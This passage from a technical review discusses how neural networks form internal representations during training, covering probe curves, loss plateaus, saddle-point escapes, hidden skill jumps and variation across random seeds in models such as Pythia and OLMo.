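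The network's routes improved later than its representation of legal moves. At step 1,500, the legal-move score was 87%, but only 3.3% of test routes stayed on real streets. That share rose to 48.5% by step 10,000, 87% by step 45,000 and 95% by the end. As with whole Othello boards, the scoring rule exaggerates the change. If a route has 60 moves and errors are independent, the four shares correspond to 94.5%, 98.8%, 99.8% and 99.9% of moves being legal.

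Vafa and colleagues' continuation test was misleading early in training. At step 200, fewer than 2% of routes stayed on the streets, but the score was already 0.40, not far below the final 0.48. The network treated the two routes in a pair alike because it made the same mistakes after both.

### Coordinates from an untrained network

Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the large model's intersection features encode latitude and longitude. They fitted a linear readout on 80% of the intersections and tested it on the rest. At layer 6, R² was 0.988 for both coordinates. For an untrained network of the same design, it was 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude.

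An untrained network has learned nothing about Manhattan, so the information must come from the inputs and the way the features are made. Averaging is a likely source, because routes through an intersection tend to start and finish nearby, and even random attention mixes the origin and destination tokens into the activations. Averaging over many routes would then give neighbouring intersections similar features. The researchers also supply part of the geography when they sort the activations by the taxi's true position.

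A training curve for latitude would therefore start at about 0.53. The trained model reaches 0.988, which closes 97% of the gap between that starting point and a perfect score. The starting point for identifying individual intersections is much lower, but not always negligible. Vafa and colleagues' linear probe was right 10% of the time on an untrained network, whereas a random guess would be right about 0.02% of the time.

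### Cities, mazes and small grids

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by number in the training data. In a network trained to calculate angles, nearby cities clustered first, while the loss was on a plateau. A map-like arrangement then formed as the loss fell. The R² of a linear probe for coordinates rose slightly before the answers improved. The arrangement was almost fixed after about 15% of training, although accuracy continued to rise.

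Park's network also started with a coarse grouping, but by distance instead of by available moves. This makes sense if the grouping that helps most with the training task forms first, since replacing a city with a close neighbour barely changes most angles.

The evidence from mazes is less detailed. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained networks to write out the shortest path through a maze, given a list of its connections. At checkpoints of two networks, they fitted linear probes to predict the maze's walls from only the activations at the token that starts the path. For the network trained on mazes with forks, the probes improved most when the network's performance rose most sharply. The other network, trained on corridors without forks, never developed a clear linear map.

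Ivanitskiy and colleagues say the evidence that the map helps to solve the maze is suggestive but incomplete. In their wider comparison of fully trained networks, some performed well without a linearly readable map. Wall probes also have a high baseline accuracy, since in a 6×6 maze without loops, a probe that always predicted the outer walls and no inner ones would be right 65% of the time.

The order in which representations appear across a network's layers is a poor guide to the order in which they form during training. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained a network on random walks over 4×4 grids and examined it only after training. The R² for coordinates rose from 0.15 at layer 1 to 0.93 at layer 8. In layers 11 and 12, the network instead grouped positions by their available moves, with the four central squares in a single cluster.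 Exact position thus appeared in earlier layers than the grouping by moves, whereas during the taxi network's training the grouping was nearly complete thousands of steps before location became precise.

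## Loss plateaus and sudden drops

On many tasks, the training loss falls a little, stays almost flat for hundreds or thousands of steps, and then drops steeply. The weights keep changing during the plateau, so features may develop inside the network long before its predictions improve. For example, Park's city network began to group nearby cities while its loss was still flat.

A feature's growth can relate to the drop in three ways, and each predicts a different probe curve.

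| Relation | Score when the drop starts | Score during the drop | Score after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature grows unseen | Well above its floor | Rises little | Flat |
| The feature forms with the drop | At its floor | Makes most of its rise | Flat |
| The feature keeps sharpening | Anywhere below its maximum | Rises | Still rising while the loss is flat |

A single feature can combine these patterns, for example by rising a third of the way in each period. Telling the patterns apart requires several checkpoints saved during the drop, which may last only a small fraction of the run.

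### What a network can do on a plateau

The height of a plateau often indicates what the network has learned so far. In the task studied in *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), each question had K possible answers, and an extra token determined which was right. The loss fell to about ln K within a few hundred steps, stayed there for thousands of steps, and then dropped to nearly zero. A network that gives the K candidates equal probability, without using the extra token, has a loss of exactly ln K, or 3.0 nats for 20 candidates. The length of the plateau depended on the total number of examples to learn. With 10,000 examples, it lasted about 1,600 steps whether K was 5 or 36.

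Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, found a similar partial solution in a small BERT model they trained to fill in 7×7 grids of numbers with about 30% of the entries hidden. Each grid was a matrix of rank 2, so the pattern in its rows and columns largely determined the hidden entries. Until about step 15,000 of 50,000, the network copied the visible entries and predicted zero for the hidden ones. Its mean squared error on hidden entries was 0.224, no better than a constant guess, since the entries had a variance of 2/9, or 0.222. By the end of training the error was 0.013, and many attention heads attended to entries in the same row or column as the one to be filled in.

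In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) looked for common features of plateaus across several tasks. In their main task, the network read 16 numbers and had to output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. If the input started with 5, 9, 14, the output started with 5, 14, 6. The network had one layer and one attention head, and every training step used 256 new sequences.

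During the plateau, the network got the first output right, which only requires copying, and mostly failed on the rest. It also repeated itself, and within about 50 steps the share of outputs identical to the next one rose to about 0.8. The hidden states at the output positions after the first became nearly parallel to each other, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95.

Meanwhile, attention was moving towards the right inputs. Gopalani and Hu measured this as

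attention progress = (attention on the inputs each output needs) / (all attention)

using absolute values, because attention in this network could be negative. The measure climbed from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and much more gradually than the loss fell. It rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely decreasing, while repetition and similarity between hidden states began to decline.

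The network found different partial solutions on other tasks.

| Task | What the network does on the plateau |
|---|---|
| Running total of a list | Gets the first output right |
| Adding numbers of up to four digits | Gets the leading digit right, which is 0 or 1 |
| Putting a list in a specified order | Outputs the right items in the wrong order |
| Counting how often each item occurs | Repeats the same output |

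Plateaus were very brief when the task was to copy or reverse a list. When the correct answer was one token repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau, so repetitive output seems easy to learn. In the running-total task, the training data never had the same output twice in a row. The network never produced the same output twice in a row either, but it still used only a few different tokens.

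Nearly parallel hidden states can still contain a readable feature. Suppose each state is the sum of a large vector shared by all positions and a smaller vector of its own, with all these vectors perpendicular to each other. If the cosine similarity is 0.95, the individual vectors account for 5% of the squared length, and a linear probe can ignore the shared vector. This fits Gopalani and Hu's measurements, since the similarity arose after the attention layer, where the vectors also grew much longer. They found the same collapse in larger language models. In four Pythia models, the similarity between states started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 by step 600.

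### Features that grow before the drop

Attention determines what information a network gathers, but probes are needed to find out what the network can do with it. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on ten algorithmic tasks and probed them for the intermediate values that a standard algorithm would compute. They call a feature quiet if it becomes readable before the loss starts to drop, and loud if it does so during or after the drop.

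Binary addition shows why a feature can stay quiet. The network writes the sum from the lowest bit upwards, and each new bit is

z = x ⊕ y ⊕ c

where x and y are the next bits of the two numbers, c is the carry from the bits before, and ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. A network that knows the carry but neither input bit still has to give 0 and 1 equal probability. Its loss on that bit stays at 0.69 nats, exactly as if it knew nothing. Knowing any two of the three values doesn't help either.

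Naidu and colleagues found that carries at early positions were readable before the loss fell, both within single training runs and across runs of different lengths. The next bit of the first number became readable only when the loss dropped or afterward. The result is clearest for addition, where the loss was almost constant until the drop. In multiplication and in a graph-search task, the loss was already falling slowly when the features that preceded the drop appeared, so they may have had some effect on predictions.

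The probes may also overstate how much the network had computed. The carry out of the first i bits is 1 exactly when

Σ 2^(j−1) (xⱼ + yⱼ) ≥ 2^i, summing over j from 1 to i

The carry can be computed by comparing a weighted sum of the earlier input bits with a threshold, which is the calculation a linear probe performs. The probe could therefore have computed the carry itself if the network had only gathered those bits. Naidu and colleagues used an untrained network as their baseline. A probe given the input bits directly would be a stricter baseline, like the one Garg built from disc placements in Othello.

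### A character count that forms with the drop

In text with a fixed line width, a writer starts a new line when the next word won't fit. To predict these line breaks, a language model has to track how many characters the current line contains, even though it reads tokens, whose lengths are not marked. This count is a simple world state. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a finished commercial model, represents the count along a curved path in its activations. The path resembles a helix in Llama-3.1-8B, according to *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026).

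Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, examined how such a path forms. He trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic fixed-width text. During training, the network's activations for different counts suddenly arranged themselves in order along a one-dimensional curve. Accurate line-break prediction began at the same time, so the count fits the second pattern in the table at the start of this section.

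Chaudhari also removed the subspace containing the count at different stages of training. Early on, this had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, removing the subspace increasingly raised the loss and made the network less likely to predict line breaks.

The absence of an early effect could mean that the count did not exist yet, or that it existed but the rest of the network did not use it. Applying a probe to the same checkpoints can distinguish these two cases.

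The growing effect also needs care, because removing a feature usually does more damage when the network has more to lose. Suppose the plateau loss is 0.50 nats and removing the count always returns the network to that level. When the loss has fallen to 0.40, the damage is 0.10. When it has fallen to 0.10, the damage is 0.40, although the network's improvement depended entirely on the count both times. A better measure of dependence is

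share of improvement lost = (loss after removal − loss) / (plateau loss − loss)

which equals 1 in both cases. If this share increased after the drop, the network would be relying on the count for more of its improvement. If it stayed constant, the growing damage would only mirror the falling loss.

### Escape from a saddle point

Chaudhari attributes the sudden change to the network escaping a saddle point, where the gradient of the loss is zero but the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. The gradient is small near such a point, so training is slow there.

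A network with only two weights shows how this produces a plateau. It multiplies its input by a to get a hidden value, multiplies that by b to get its output, and has to reproduce the input. For inputs of average squared size 1, the loss is

L = ½ (1 − ab)²

The gradient for a is −b(1 − ab), and the gradient for b is −a(1 − ab). If both weights are close to zero, so are both gradients. The network gains little from a stronger hidden value while it barely uses that value, and little from using it more while the value is so weak. If both weights start at α and the training steps are very small, then

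d(ab)/dt = 2ab (1 − ab)

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With α = 0.01, training goes as follows.

| Time t | Product ab | Loss, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.005 | 98.9% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.3% |

Between times 0 and 2, the product grows about 54-fold while the loss falls by about 1%. The product grows at a nearly constant percentage rate until it is large enough to affect the loss, and nothing special happens at time 3 or 4.

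Chaudhari reports two signs of such an escape in the line-break network. First, a direction of negative curvature appears only temporarily. Similarly, in the two-weight network, the curvature along the line a = b is −1 + 3ab, which is negative at first and turns positive once ab passes one third. Second, the changes to the attention weights had low rank, meaning they were concentrated in a few directions, as expected if the network leaves the saddle along the few directions that lower the loss.

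He also varied the scale of the initial weights and found that the transition became slower as the scale decreased. In the two-weight network, ab reaches one half at a time of about ln(1/α), which is 2.3 for α = 0.1, 4.6 for α = 0.01 and 6.9 for α = 0.001. But for any small α, ab takes about 2.2 units of time to go from 0.1 to 0.9. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the plateau without making the drop more gradual. The drop then takes up a smaller share of a longer run, so w, the measure of abruptness used in this reference, decreases.

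A two-weight example matches a transformer only qualitatively. Barez and colleagues note that theorists have worked out, mainly for deep linear networks, how networks move from one saddle to the next, and that the link to specialised attention heads in realistic transformers is not fully established. Changing the initial scale also affects everything else the network learns, so a longer plateau does not by itself show that the character count was the feature that was slow to grow.

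The saddle account also doesn't determine how long before a drop in loss a feature can form. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) proves that this gap can be very large in a simplified model. In one example, feature learning happens within 13 steps, and the loss changes by at most 1% in that time. The theorem guarantees a 3% drop in loss only by step 6,091.

### A recurring order of skills

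Some networks go through several plateaus and drops in one run. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained four-layer transformers on facts about finite groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the hours on a clock with addition. Each sequence contained about 200 facts like "ab=c", and the letters changed meaning from one sequence to the next. Those meanings were hidden, so the network had to infer the relations between letters from the earlier facts in the sequence.

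Todd and colleagues tested every checkpoint on problems designed for particular skills.

| Order | Skill | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting the equals signs and commas | First sharp drop in the loss |
| 2 | Knowing which letters belong to the same group | Follows soon after |
| 3 | Copying the answer from an identical fact, then from a reversed one | Another sharp drop |
| 4 | Recognising an identity element; ruling out impossible answers | Both improve gradually |
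| 5 | Combining several facts to derive a new one | Comes last and remains incomplete |

An identity element leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, as zero does in addition. At about the time the network learned group membership, it began to favour the two letters in the question as possible answers, which gave it about 50% accuracy on identity problems. It learned to suppress the identity element only later. Todd and colleagues suggest that identity problems and elimination improved together because both depend on suppressing wrong answers.

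The behaviours appeared in the same order across seeds and training settings. However, the probes for group membership used activations from the finished model, so the network could have encoded membership before it showed in its predictions. The skill curves are also somewhat noisy. Each test used 128 examples, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

### Why the total loss can hide a jump

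The usual loss curve averages over all tokens. If a new skill lowers the loss by 0.5 nats on each token it affects, but affects only 1% of tokens, the average falls by 0.005 nats. Differences between batches can easily hide a change that small.

In-Context Algebra shows how much a skill's visibility in the loss curve depends on its share of the data. Each fact takes up five tokens, two of which are the equals sign and the comma. If a network started by guessing equally among all 18 tokens, learning to predict these two would cut its average loss by up to 1.16 nats. Identity recognition solves about 4% of the training questions beyond those that copying can solve, and only one token in five is an answer, so the skill affects about 0.8% of tokens. Even if it lowered the loss on each of those tokens by 2 nats, the average would fall by only 0.017 nats.

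Many such jumps add up to a smooth curve if they happen at different times. Suppose a network learns 200 skills, each instantly, at evenly spaced moments over 100,000 steps, and each lowers the average loss by 0.005 nats. The total falls by 1 nat in tiny steps 500 training steps apart, which looks like a straight line. More generally, if S is the combined saving from all the skills and F(t) is the fraction of it that the network has gained by step t,

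L(t) = L(0) − S · F(t)

When every jump is quick, the shape of F depends on how the jumps are spread over time, and we can infer almost nothing from it about how abrupt each one is. Even a smooth power law, like the one in the Mess3 runs, could be the sum of many small jumps.

Chen and colleagues found that when they suppressed BERT's attention to grammatical links, the validation loss declined smoothly, but the network's use of context improved in a series of separate jumps. It improved first on the longest runs of words and later on shorter ones, the reverse of what the low-order-first hypothesis predicts.

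Researchers can look for hidden jumps by splitting up the loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split it by token and by direction of movement in the space of weights. If the weights change by Δθ between two checkpoints, the part of the change in loss on token x that belongs to direction b is approximately

(b · ∇L(x)) × (b · Δθ)

plus a correction for curvature. They added up these parts over training, which gives each token one curve per direction, and then grouped tokens with similar curves.

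They tested the method on a transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying. Only 51% of the tokens in the best of these groups involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best group found by direction. About 36% of the groups found by direction had a jump after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did. They found similar jumps in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, for particular grammatical constructions such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

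A jump along one direction is weaker evidence than a jump in the loss on a group of tokens, because movement along other directions can cancel it. Kangaslahti and colleagues found that some directions lowered the loss on one kind of noun phrase while raising it on another.

The loss can also drop sharply without a sharp change in any single component. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many attention heads gradually learned to copy earlier patterns, and their combined effect made the loss drop sharply.

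### What would show that a representation causes the drop

A feature that forms only after a sudden drop in loss cannot have caused it, but one that forms before or during the drop may still be a by-product. Removing the feature from a trained network shows whether that network uses it. To show that the feature's growth caused the drop, experimenters have to change the feature during training and see whether the drop comes earlier or later. If its growth was the cause, supplying the feature early should shorten the plateau and suppressing it should lengthen the plateau, while similar changes to other parts of the network should do neither.

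Gopalani and Hu come closest to this set of tests, though for an attention pattern, not for an encoded state.

| Change to the network | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention on the needed inputs by 10 from the start | Shorter plateau; similarity between hidden states peaks at about 0.6 |
| Multiply it by 0.2 or 0.5 | Longer plateau |
| Start with the final attention weights and embeddings, and train the rest | No significant plateau |
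| Start with the final MLP, or the final embeddings and readout, and train the rest | Plateau remains |

These results are good evidence that learning where to attend was the bottleneck in this task. Multiplying attention by 10 also strengthens the signal that reaches later layers, so a useful control would be to do the same for inputs the network doesn't need.

The right attention pattern does not lower the error on its own. In the matrix study, Gopalani and colleagues inserted the fully trained network's attention weights into a network saved during the plateau, without training it further. The error on hidden entries barely changed, from 0.224 to 0.225, because the other parts of the network had not yet learned to use the information that the new attention weights gathered.

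Most of the causal evidence for encoded features comes from trained networks. Naidu and colleagues found that removing the carry direction lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points more than removing a random direction did for 16-bit addition, and by 75 points more for 64-bit addition. Removing the direction for the next input bit gave erratic results, with extra accuracy losses of 0, 93 and 6 points for 16, 32 and 64 bits. The carry results show that these networks came to depend on the carry, but not whether its early growth caused the drop in loss. Todd and colleagues traced copying to a single attention head. Transferring that head's activity from a sequence where copying was possible to one where it wasn't raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average. This identifies the mechanism for copying in the trained network, but only its timing links it to the earlier drop in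 loss.

Chaudhari's removals are more informative about training because he repeated them as the character count developed. The network came to depend on the count over the same period in which its predictions improved. To test directly whether learning to count causes the plateau, experimenters could give the network the count as an extra input from the first step. If it does, the plateau should disappear. Suppressing the count throughout training should then prolong the plateau, but experimenters would have to search for the count again at every checkpoint, because the network could encode it in other directions.

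## Differences between runs with different random seeds

Most of the training curves described so far come from a single run. Retraining the network with a different seed changes the initial weights, the order of the data, or both. The new run may never form the representation, form it at a different step, or form another encoding that works just as well.

These outcomes are easy to confuse because a representation missing at the last checkpoint might have appeared with more training, and a probe designed for one encoding can fail on a network that uses another.

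### Two ways to track a shuffle

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) give the clearest case of runs that settle on different encodings. They trained language models to track three or five objects through 100 shuffles and output the order after each one. Since the training target was the world state itself, every successful run had to represent the order in some form.

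Any shuffle is equivalent to a series of swaps, each between two objects, and its parity is even or odd depending on the number of swaps. Of the six possible orders of three objects, ABC, BCA and CAB are an even number of swaps from ABC, and BAC, ACB and CBA are an odd number. A network can find the parity of the current order just by counting the odd shuffles so far, regardless of their sequence. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders.

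Some of the trained networks used what Li, Guo and Andreas call the associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven layers are enough for 100. The others used the parity-associative algorithm, which finds the parity in early layers and works out the rest of the order by combining shuffles.

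| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the exact order | Improves roughly exponentially with depth | Same |
| Linear probe for parity | Fails at every layer, or succeeds only at the last | Succeeds from an early layer |
| Attention in early layers | No preference for odd shuffles | Some heads attend mainly to odd shuffles |
| Outputs during training | Parity and order improve together | Parity first, then order |

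In some networks, a linear probe can read the exact order but not its parity. This can happen when the six orders lie at the corners of a hexagon, with even and odd orders alternating. A straight line can cut off any one corner, but no straight line separates the three even corners from the three odd ones. In the parity-associative networks for three objects, the orders instead formed a triangular prism, with the even orders at one end and the odd orders at the other, so a flat plane separates them. Researchers who probed checkpoints only for parity could conclude that some perfectly accurate networks had never learned it.

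The encodings also varied within the second group. Each even order shared an edge of the prism with an odd one, but the pairings differed from run to run.

The order of learning therefore depends on the run. Only one of the two groups learns parity before the exact order, so a study of a single run would have missed this difference. The evidence on timing comes from the networks' outputs, and the detailed analysis follows only two Pythia runs, one from each group. In both, the network mastered short sequences before long ones. In the parity-associative run, the network learned parity over the full 100 shuffles before it could give the exact order over that length.

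### What decides which algorithm a run learns

Li, Guo and Andreas varied the architecture, size, initial weights and training data, with up to 12 different data orders. Some runs learned the associative algorithm and others the parity-associative one, even when only the data order differed. Size had little effect on which algorithm a network learned, but architecture and initial weights had a large effect. GPT-2 networks split about evenly between the two, whether or not they were pretrained on text. Pythia networks tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

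Training on another task first could determine which algorithm a network learned. Networks that first learned to predict parity then used the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia networks that would otherwise have favoured the associative algorithm. Networks that first learned to predict tokens in artificial documents, where each topic favoured certain tokens, always learned the associative algorithm. Training first to predict random tokens did not change how often networks learned each algorithm.

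Starting with short sequences did not influence which algorithm a network learned, but it helped to show when the runs diverged. Five GPT-2 networks were trained on sequences of 10 shuffles, then 25, 50 and 100. All five handled 25 shuffles perfectly. When training moved on to 50, two networks generalised to the longer sequences and were found to have learned the associative algorithm, while the three that failed to generalise had learned the parity-associative one. Until then, accuracy had not distinguished the two groups.

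### Fifty runs of Pythia

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger set of repeated runs. It adds nine new runs to the original Pythia run at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten seeds per size and 50 runs in total. Each run has 154 checkpoints over 143,000 steps. All the runs used the same collection of text, but each seed changed both the initial weights and the contents of the batches, so comparing the runs can't separate their effects.

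They fitted fresh probes for seven properties of language, such as parts of speech and sentiment, which are not world states but can be probed in the same way. The probes' scores and description lengths followed similar paths across seeds, starting to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelling off around step 10,000. The angle between the probes' subspaces at successive checkpoints also changed similarly across seeds. It grew until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000, and then shrank to around 20° by the end of training.

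The models' individual answers were less stable. On multiple-choice questions, van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of the original run, using

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between runs, measured by κ, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, possibly because all the models favoured the same wrong answers at first, then settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer about 63% of the time. Runs with nearly equal accuracy can get different questions right.

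Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern in next-token probabilities. Using five of the seeds, they measured the KL divergence between runs of the same size. The runs became more alike between steps 16 and 256, as they learned how common each token is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, and slowly converged again. Runs of the smallest models ended up about as different as they had been at the start. The loss fell throughout, so the runs were getting closer to the true distribution even while they grew apart.

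### The outlier runs

Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, had loss spikes during training and a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that the final output probabilities of these two runs also differ much more from those of the other seeds than those differ from one another. Fehlauer and colleagues' five seeds include seed 3, so their results for the largest model contain one of the outliers.

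Van der Wal and colleagues examined the outliers with training maps, a method from *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The method summarises each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their size and variance, and fits a hidden Markov model to the sequence, with hidden states that represent stages of training. Normal runs passed through the stages in order, while the two outliers returned to earlier stages and entered one of the stages too early, long before their accuracy suffered. This was of limited use as a warning, because reliably predicting a run's final accuracy required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

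Even without the outliers, the largest model was the least consistent in its timing. The first change of stage came at step 2,000 in every run of the 160-million-parameter model, but at step 18,000 on average in the 410-million-parameter model, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps. This weakens the general finding that training follows a stable timetable.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

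If a skill either forms or doesn't, results across seeds can be bimodal, meaning they cluster around two values with few in between. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest networks all failed. At many larger sizes, one group of seeds did well and another did badly, and the share of successful runs grew with size.

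The scoring rule can't fully explain the two groups. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, and this all-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate small differences, as it does for whole Othello boards. But the runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the largest loss on any token in the answer.

They found the same pattern in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its last attention layer and its readout with random weights, using 80 different seeds, and trained it on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. One group of runs scored close to 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. The rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The training losses formed a single smooth cluster, so a run with an ordinary loss may still lack the skill.

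Some networks that appear to fail have learned a different rule. In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions. Their training examples fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order. On test sentences that distinguished the rules, following the grammatical rule gives a score of 100% and following the word-order rule gives 0%. Most of the six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the word-order rule, much as some of the shuffle-tracking networks never used parity.

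### The same jump at different steps

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the ten Pythia seeds per size to find the first checkpoint at which a model gave the right next token for a single prompt, such as one that repeats a string of numbers. The probability of the right token usually jumped between consecutive checkpoints, but the training step at which this happened varied widely between seeds. Some small models never gave the right token in the available training, whereas all ten seeds succeeded on the repetition prompt at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also tended to succeed earlier.

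Even within one run, a model can start to succeed on different prompts for the same skill at different points in training. A single prompt is therefore not enough to date the skill as a whole.

The order of learning can vary too. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of 16 bits, followed by 16 outputs that each depended on three of those bits. The networks learned the outputs one at a time, each with a sudden drop in loss, and the order differed between seeds. The outputs were about equally hard and none depended on another, so nothing in the task favoured a particular order. A fixed order is more plausible when one feature is easier to compute than another or is a step towards computing it.

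Other studies measured how far the timing spreads.

- Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with about 12,000 parameters to add digits and keep only the last digit of the sum. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped sharply in all ten runs, but between epochs 320 and 760, so the slowest run took 2.4 times as long as the fastest.
- *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured similar jumps with five seeds in each of ten settings. The standard deviation of the timing was typically 8% of the mean. It reached 18% in a setting where some runs barely made the jump before training ended.
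- *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared three seeds in each of six settings and found little variation in when induction heads formed.

How much the timing varies between seeds can depend on the setting, so a small spread in one experiment is weak evidence of a small spread in another.

### Why an average can look gradual

Suppose five runs last 100,000 steps each, and each run's probe score jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step. The jumps come at steps 10,000, 30,000, 50,000, 70,000 and 90,000.

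| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 60,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 80,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The average climbs steadily through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, although no single run ever has any of these scores. The average's w, the share of training between the 10% and 90% marks, is 0.8, the same as for a score that rises in a straight line, while each run's own w is almost zero. The average at any step equals the share of runs that have already jumped, so its shape reflects the spread of the onsets and not the speed of learning.

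Psychologists knew about this problem long before it came up in neural networks. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience, traces warnings about group averages back to the 1930s. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* describes people who discover a rule suddenly but at different times, so the group seems to learn it gradually.

Plotting every run separately avoids the problem. If only an average is available, the standard deviation between runs can help. In the example, it is 0.49 at step 60,000, almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1. A small standard deviation halfway up the curve would mean that the runs were rising together. Experimenters can also align the runs by onset before averaging, but this can create a false jump if the scores are noisy, because each onset is likely to fall where noise pushed the score up.

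### How many runs support the main findings

| Study | Finding | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rofin and colleagues | Training signals behind the Othello board encoding | 1 |
| Chawla and colleagues | Shared board encodings in Othello variants | 1 per game or pair of games |
| Jin and Rinard | Three phases in learning Karel | 1 |
| Beckmann and colleagues | Legal moves mature before exact location | 1 |
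| Farrugia-Roberts | Smooth improvement on Mess3 | 16 |
| Farrugia-Roberts | Late rise in probe error on Mess3 | 1 |
| Todd and colleagues | Order of skills in algebra | 1 in detail, with similar patterns in others |
| Li, Guo and Andreas | Two ways to track a shuffle | Up to 12 data orders, 2 runs in detail |

Error bars often show variation between test sequences or board squares within one network rather than variation between runs, so they can be very narrow even if another seed would give a different result.

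Suppose a pattern, such as one feature forming before another, appears in all n runs of an experiment. The exceptions could still make up as much as

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

of all possible runs, at 95% confidence. This limit is 95% for one run, 63% for three, 45% for five, 26% for ten and 17% for sixteen. Getting it below 5% takes 59 runs. The 16 smooth Mess3 curves are therefore good evidence that smooth improvement is typical, but they can't exclude a minority of abrupt runs. A single run shows only that a pattern is possible, unless there is a separate reason to expect it, such as one feature being needed to compute the other.

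### What a claim about order or timing needs

Claims about the order in which features form should be based on comparisons within each run. If feature A forms at steps 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 in three runs, and feature B forms at steps 3,000, 7,000 and 11,000, the two ranges overlap almost completely, yet A forms first every time. Comparing only the average onsets would hide this consistency. A can also form earlier than B on average but later in many of the runs.

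A study has to count runs that never reach the onset. Leaving them out makes a feature seem more reliable and earlier than it is, because the slowest runs are the most likely to end before reaching it. A study can report the share of runs that reached the onset by a given step without guessing when the others would have reached it.

To compare two training methods, experimenters should use the same set of seeds for both. Ootani did this after single runs had suggested that changing the number of CPU threads, or switching from a CPU to a GPU, could determine whether a network generalised. Changing the thread count reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, and changing the device reversed it for 19 of 100, but neither change detectably affected the overall success rate. The reversals came from tiny differences in rounding. A seed therefore fully determines a run only if the hardware and software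 settings also stay the same.

Ten seeds are still few for such comparisons. With ten seeds, Ootani treats differences in success rate of less than about 30 percentage points as noise. In one experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, some skills tended to appear earlier if a model first trained on artificial data, but they give a similar warning about this result because they used only four seeds.

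Running more seeds also can't show whether a result holds for other architectures or data. A hundred runs of Pythia from random weights would probably have suggested that networks usually learn parity first, but starting from pretrained weights would have suggested the opposite.

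## What the public Pythia and OLMo checkpoints show

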